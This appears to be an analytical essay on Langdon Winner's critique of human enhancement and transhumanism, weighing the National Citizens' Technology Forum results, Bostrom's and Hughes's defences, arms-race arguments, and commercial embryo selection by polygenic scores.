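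They were even more cautious about particular devices. Before the discussions they supported "bionic eyes" and were neutral about implants for communicating with computers or other people. Afterwards they opposed both, and of the five enhancements on the questionnaire they supported only implants to detect disease early. The background document may have contributed to this change. One of its fictional scenes advertises a brain chip that feeds data to its owner at night, but the owner then needs nine months of classes and has to wear a magnetic cage to sleep.

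These results do not support Winner's prediction that the public would be "profoundly distressed". Worry increased, but nearly everyone remained hopeful, and average support for government spending fell only to about the middle of the scale. North Carolina State University's headline, *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*, is accurate but does not mention that people remained hopeful.

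The Forum did not directly test his prediction, though. Winner had spoken of a successor species, while the organisers asked about implants, drugs and the cost of enhancement. Someone might welcome a chip that detects cancer and still be appalled by a plan to replace humanity. Winner was also predicting what would happen once the public learned of such plans, but Cobb (2011), one of the Forum's organisers, reported that Americans still knew little about nanotechnology or human enhancement.

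The participants were not a fair sample of the public either. They had answered advertisements in newspapers and on the internet, and the organisers required them to have internet access. Hamlett and colleagues report that 41 per cent were liberals, compared with 25 per cent nationally, and 14 per cent were conservatives, compared with 36 per cent nationally. Almost a third had been to graduate school, compared with 9 per cent of the nation. If conservatives are more inclined to object to altering human nature, the Forum may have understated public unease. Winner had asked for disinterested citizens. The organisers did exclude a few applicants with conflicts of interest, but the Foresight Institute's *National Citizen's Technology Forum held on nanotechnology* mentions that one of the institute's "Senior Associates" was a participant. The institute's president had testified beside Winner.

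The panels' recommendations support Winner better than the questionnaires do. All six panels were concerned about whether regulation would be effective, and all six wanted better public information, including more panels like their own. Five wanted research funding to put treating disease before enhancement, the kind of priority Winner thought the public would set if asked. Five wanted fair access, and three wanted to protect the right to refuse enhancement. But five also wanted public and private investment to continue, and four wanted ethicists to have a formal role in decisions, so those four evidently did not share Winner's low opinion of ethicists.

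Rohrabacher's fears about such panels look exaggerated in this case. Participants' average score on six factual questions rose from 4 to 5.3, and about 90 per cent agreed that their panel's report reflected their own preferences. The greater weakness was that nobody in government had to respond. In Denmark, the parliament's own Board of Technology organises the conferences and helps pass on the results. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later chapter on the experiment, acknowledges that the Forum's results had no formal or direct link to policy makers' decisions. The participants seem to have noticed this, because by the end they had less faith that their opinions could affect political outcomes, even though they felt more competent to discuss such issues.

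## What defenders of enhancement answer, and where the two sides part

Kurzweil had only a few minutes to answer Winner at the hearing. Two other transhumanists, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, published fuller defences of enhancement soon afterwards. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Hughes later became its secretary. Neither man's essay mentions Winner. Both were replying mainly to writers who wanted to ban enhancement, so only some of their arguments bear on his critique.

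### Dignity, choice and access

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers a group he calls bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to modify human nature. Their two main fears are that becoming posthuman would degrade people and that posthumans would enslave or kill everyone else.

Bostrom answers the first fear by separating two meanings of dignity: moral status, which is every person's right to a basic level of respect, and excellence, which people have in very different degrees. He sees no reason why posthumans should lack either, and he does not think that giving respect to new beings would take it from existing ones. Western societies once reserved full moral status for a few, then extended it to men without property, women and non-white peoples without taking it from those who already had it.

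The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the people those societies had excluded were no more capable than those who excluded them and had less power. Posthumans would have greater capacities than anyone else, so the harder question is whether they would go on respecting ordinary humans. Bostrom answers that laws and institutions already stop strong citizens from enslaving weak ones and do not depend on everyone having equal abilities.

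He also wants individuals to decide which enhancements to use, and parents to decide for their future children. People disagree deeply about these technologies, so he thinks no authority should impose one answer. The law should step in when someone uses this freedom to harm another person, for instance through a genetic change that would injure a child. Those who dislike other people's choices may use persuasion and education. Much of this argument's force comes from the history of eugenics laws, under which American officials forcibly sterilised about 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963.

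Bostrom describes transhumanism as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. Transhumanists commonly trace this tradition back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 to master nature through experiment to improve human life. Winner also starts his history with Bacon, but he thinks the advocates of a posthuman future have dropped Bacon's promise that humanity would benefit. The claim that transhumanism continues Bacon's project is convincing when the goal is a drug that prevents dementia, but less convincing when the goal is to create beings whom nobody now alive will become.

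In *Humanism for personhood*, Hughes (2004) starts from John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same being at different times and places. Hughes thinks rights belong to persons in this sense, whatever their species. Great apes, posthumans and machines might therefore qualify, while fetuses and the brain-dead do not. He calls the view that rights depend on being human "human-racism".

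Hughes would judge a society's fairness by how widely it provides what people need to reach their full potential. These needs include food, housing and education, along with technologies from vaccination to genetic engineering and implants. Libertarian transhumanists had trusted the market to spread such things, but Hughes says government should make them safe and available to all. He calls his position democratic transhumanism.

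Hughes shares Winner's distrust of the market, but he leaves less for the public to decide. He has already concluded that people have a right to enhance themselves, so the public only has to arrange fair access. Winner wants the public to consider first whether the research deserves funding.

### Replacement or continuation

Bostrom doubts that enhancement would split humanity into two species. He expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with people who have none. He notes that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth, but don't. He also suggests that people today might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, since they read, live in cities and live about three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene. If change continues in steps like these, each taken by someone who wants it, it would not amount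 to one group of people replacing another.

This is a good reply to the phrase "successor species". It is weaker against Winner's older idea of reverse adaptation, which also happens in small steps. No one decided that American schools should care less about writing, but a series of sensible decisions about testing had that effect. Parents who each choose a modest improvement could likewise produce a population that none of them would have chosen. Bostrom could answer that hunter-gatherers never voted for civilisation either, and that their descendants are glad of it. But civilisation shaped those descendants' tastes, so their approval is weak evidence that the change was good.

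The continuum also covers only modified humans. Moravec expected robots to displace people through economic competition, with no chain of intermediate beings. Bostrom treats that possibility separately. He writes that anyone who creates a being able to take over the planet is obliged to ensure it has humane inclinations, and that a programmer should have to make a strong case that launching a superintelligence is safer than the alternative. This requirement needs an authority that can hear the case and refuse it. So when machines would literally replace humans, Bostrom no longer relies on individual choice and comes close to Winner's demand for a public decision. In 2005 he called the scenario science fiction but thought it might become a concern within a few decades, and it already has.

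### If rivals will not stop

In written testimony to the House Committee on Science, Peterson made a more serious argument for inevitability than the slogans Winner had collected. She wrote that many countries were already funding nanotechnology because they expected economic and military advantages. If law-abiding nations held back, others would take the lead, and for a democracy that would amount to "unilateral disarmament". She added that other countries paid scientists less and that some ignored intellectual property rules. She said China was spending the equivalent of about $300 million and might surprise everyone.

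Peterson thought delay could also make the technology more dangerous. A project to build molecular factories would then have been large and easy to monitor. As tools improved around the world, smaller teams could do the same work in places that are hard to monitor. She therefore recommended a fast, well-funded project, open to international participation and combined with arms control. She reported estimates that it could succeed in 10 to 15 years.

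Kurzweil objected to Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research. He thought a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people, but he accepted narrow prohibitions, such as the industry's own rule on self-replicating machines.

Winner's attack on inevitability talk does not refute Peterson's forecast. He may be right that promoters use the word "inevitable" to silence other people, but a forecast can be correct even when the people making it have an interest in being believed. To answer Peterson, Winner would need to show that rivals could agree to stop, or that a country could safely let them go first.

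Winner made a start on the first of these when Brad Miller, a North Carolina Democrat, asked what other countries were doing about the ethical issues. Winner said a global economy needed global discussion, and suggested exploring new transnational institutions for it. An agreement among rivals would remove their reason to race. He did not explain how such an institution would deal with a country that refused to join or cheated. Peterson, who wanted inspections, had given that problem more thought.

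The record of past restraint is mixed. Winner told Congress that Americans had stopped building nuclear power plants, "possibly forever". Other countries kept building them, and two new reactors in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, but the American pause lasted for decades and no foreign competitor forced the United States to end it early. Biological weapons are a better example of what Peterson fears. The United States renounced them in 1969 and most countries later joined a treaty against them, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme.

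Human reproduction is closer to Winner's subject. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many governments prohibited the cloning of people. By the mid-2020s nobody had produced credible evidence of a cloned child. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year, although competition could have led China to protect him instead.

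These cases suggest that countries can restrain a technology for a long time when it offers them little advantage and most people find it repugnant. Human cloning offers no military advantage, but greater intelligence, in people or machines, might bring wealth and military power, so the success against cloning is a weak guide to whether countries would restrain efforts to increase intelligence. The molecular factories that Peterson forecast have not appeared, but technical difficulty explains their absence at least as well as restraint does.

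### Embryo selection and the promise of access

Hughes and Winner disagree about who will get enhancements, and both can cite history. Hughes mentions vaccines, electricity and the printed word, which all eventually reached most people. Winner replies that promoters of new technology have usually promised equality and have usually been wrong. A service that American companies began to market more widely in 2025 allows an early test of this disagreement.

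A couple undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often has several embryos and must choose which to implant. Laboratories can read the DNA in a few cells from each. A company then adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to produce a polygenic score, a rough prediction of a trait. Parents have used these scores to choose embryos with a lower risk of disease. Some companies now also offer predictions of height and intelligence.

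In 2025 Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo for a genetic report focused on disease. Nucleus Genomics advertised a $5,999 analysis of up to 20 embryos that included intelligence scores. Herasight charged as much as $50,000. Patients also had to pay for IVF, which commonly costs $15,000 or more per cycle in the United States.

Couples who pay for embryo selection get modest gains. Geneticists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and their colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height, compared with choosing at random. Many couples have fewer than ten embryos, which reduces the gain. Companies with newer scores advertise larger effects, but even several more points would leave the children well within the ordinary human range. This trade does not divide the species, and Bostrom's continuum describes it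 well.

The distribution looks more like what Winner predicted. Wealthy patients buy the service first, and companies have decided which traits to offer. Hughes would reply that governments can pay for it, and they could, since Israel already funds IVF for most women until they have two children. But a subsidy would leave two problems. Researchers built most polygenic scores from the DNA of people of European descent, so the scores predict less accurately for everyone else. And some advantages, such as height, are useful mainly because other people lack them. Transhumanist philosophers recognise the second problem and recommend promoting improvements that help others too, such as stronger immune systems, but the companies sell height predictions anyway because customers want them.

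Rules on embryo selection differ sharply between countries. No federal law in the United States forbids parents to choose an embryo for its predicted intelligence. British law lets clinics test embryos for serious inherited conditions, but not select them for intelligence or height. By the end of 2025, however, some patients at British clinics had obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company for scoring, so families with enough money could get around the British rule. This is a problem for anyone who, like Winner, relies on citizens' panels in one country, and a reason to take seriously Hughes's call for global institutions.

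Embryo selection thus supports Winner's view only for a technology's first years, since prices may still fall, as they did for many of Hughes's examples.

### Private choice or public decision

Bostrom's principles would leave embryo selection to parents. He considers the philosopher Hans Jonas's objection that planners today would hold power over defenceless people in the future. Bostrom replies that more advanced descendants could reverse any change they disliked, and that the alternative to parental choice is chance, which gives some children terrible diseases. He adds that people once wrongly predicted that children conceived by IVF would suffer psychological damage.

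The comparison with chance is strong when applied to disease. The claim about reversal is weaker because it relies on future technology. An adult today cannot undo a choice of embryo, which counts against such choices by Winner's test of reversibility. Bostrom might fairly answer that nobody can undo an ordinary conception either.

Winner disagrees with Bostrom mostly about the decisions made before a parent chooses an enhancement. Researchers, investors and governments have already decided which products are available. Leaving each purchase to the customer gives the public no influence over those decisions. Bostrom recommends public debate to help people choose wisely, but he does not propose using it to set research priorities.

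Democratic control does not always prevent abuse, since elected legislatures passed the American sterilisation laws. A majority might also forbid a harmless treatment because it found the result strange. Winner's proposals largely avoid this risk, since his panels would only advise and his main question to Congress was about public money. A citizen can consistently want voters to decide which research to fund and adults to decide which safe treatments to use. The two sides conflict most directly over changes to children and over projects that would unavoidably affect people who did not choose them.

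### Whether Winner needs a fixed human nature

Francis Fukuyama, a political theorist who published *Our Posthuman Future* in 2002, objects to enhancement on different grounds. According to Bostrom, Fukuyama thinks all humans share an essential quality, which he calls "Factor X", that gives them equal dignity and a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He fears that altering people could destroy the basis of equal rights. He therefore has to say what the quality is and why a posthuman would lack it. Bostrom calls the quality mysterious, but his main argument is that moral status is not a fixed quantity.

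Winner's questions about who pays, who benefits and who decides do not depend on Factor X. They would matter just as much if human nature had no fixed content, which is why he could decline at the hearing to define what a human is.

Winner's wish that superhuman intelligence never arrive needs more support than an objection to procedure. Suppose that a fair set of citizens' panels studied the subject for a year and recommended creating posthumans. If Winner objected only to the procedure, he would have to accept the result. Fukuyama could still call it a mistake. Winner's word "ghoulish" suggests that he would too, but he would then need a further reason. Without appealing to a fixed human essence, he could argue that people now alive have an interest in not being displaced, or that they reasonably care about the survival of their communities. He develops neither argument in his testimony,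 and a defender of enhancement is entitled to ask for one.

### A later critic

In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, takes several of the same political points further. He does not mention Winner, so the resemblance does not prove influence. He too objects that talk of inevitability hides political struggles over who will bear the burdens of a technology, and he uses the same example of nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter". He also notes the paradox that people who celebrate everything artificial describe progress as though it were a force of nature.

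Carrico then applies the question of who benefits to the word "enhancement". A treatment improves somebody for some purpose, and usually makes them less suited to others. For example, training that makes a student better at compulsory examinations may leave less room for critical thinking. People who call such a change an enhancement without saying what it is for assume an agreement about purposes that does not exist. This argument is a useful addition to Winner's case because it applies even if every citizen receives the treatment free. It is weaker against improvements that serve almost any purpose, such as a longer healthy life.

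However, he rejects Winner's appeal to harmony with nature. In his view, transhumanists want to engineer an ideal human, bioconservatives want to preserve a normal one, and both would let a self-appointed elite overrule what informed, consenting people want. He calls both positions eugenic. On safe treatments that adults freely choose, his position is therefore closer to Bostrom's than his hostile tone suggests.

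Carrico wrote that faster chips were no more likely to produce a superintelligent machine than a growing pile of sand was. Progress since then has made that comparison untenable, but it does not affect his argument about who should control such machines. His political criticism, like Winner's, is safer when it does not depend on the technology failing.

### Winner's later statements

Winner has said little about transhumanism since 2004. In *The ideology of "innovation"* (2014), he told an interviewer that "innovation" had replaced "progress" as the word people use without examining it. Many people no longer believed that progress would benefit everyone, as it had seemed to promise, whereas innovation promises that the innovator may get rich and that some of the wealth will trickle down. This continues his earlier complaint that promoters had stopped telling the public what it would gain.

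In a talk in New York in October 2014, which he posted on the same blog, he dismissed transhumanism and the "singularity" (a predicted moment when machine intelligence transforms the world) in a single sentence. He called them little more than "pet schemes of isolated technophiles" who hoped for money from the newly rich of Silicon Valley. His description of their funding was shrewd, but it raises a problem for his own argument. In 2003 he had asked why taxpayers should fund research on posthumans. That question loses its force when private investors pay, and the public then needs some other means of influence, such as regulation.

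The word "isolated" was a misjudgement, since expectations that once seemed peculiar to Kurzweil and a few others have spread through the leading AI companies. Winner also made confident forecasts. He told the New York audience that the technological future of the twentieth-century visionaries had "almost certainly been cancelled", and in Lisbon the year before he had predicted that the end of cheap oil would force industrial civilisation to power down "rather soon". American oil production later reached record levels. Winner's forecasts can be as overconfident as the inevitability claims he criticises, and they need the same scrutiny.

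In more recent statements, Winner returns to the subject of democracy. Tech Policy Lab's (2021) summary of one of his lectures describes a public that has learned to accept whatever Silicon Valley produces, even when it undermines privacy and concentrates wealth and power in few hands. Bennett reports that in his prize lecture that year, Winner urged the new Biden administration to revive the Office of Technology Assessment and build citizens' panels into it.
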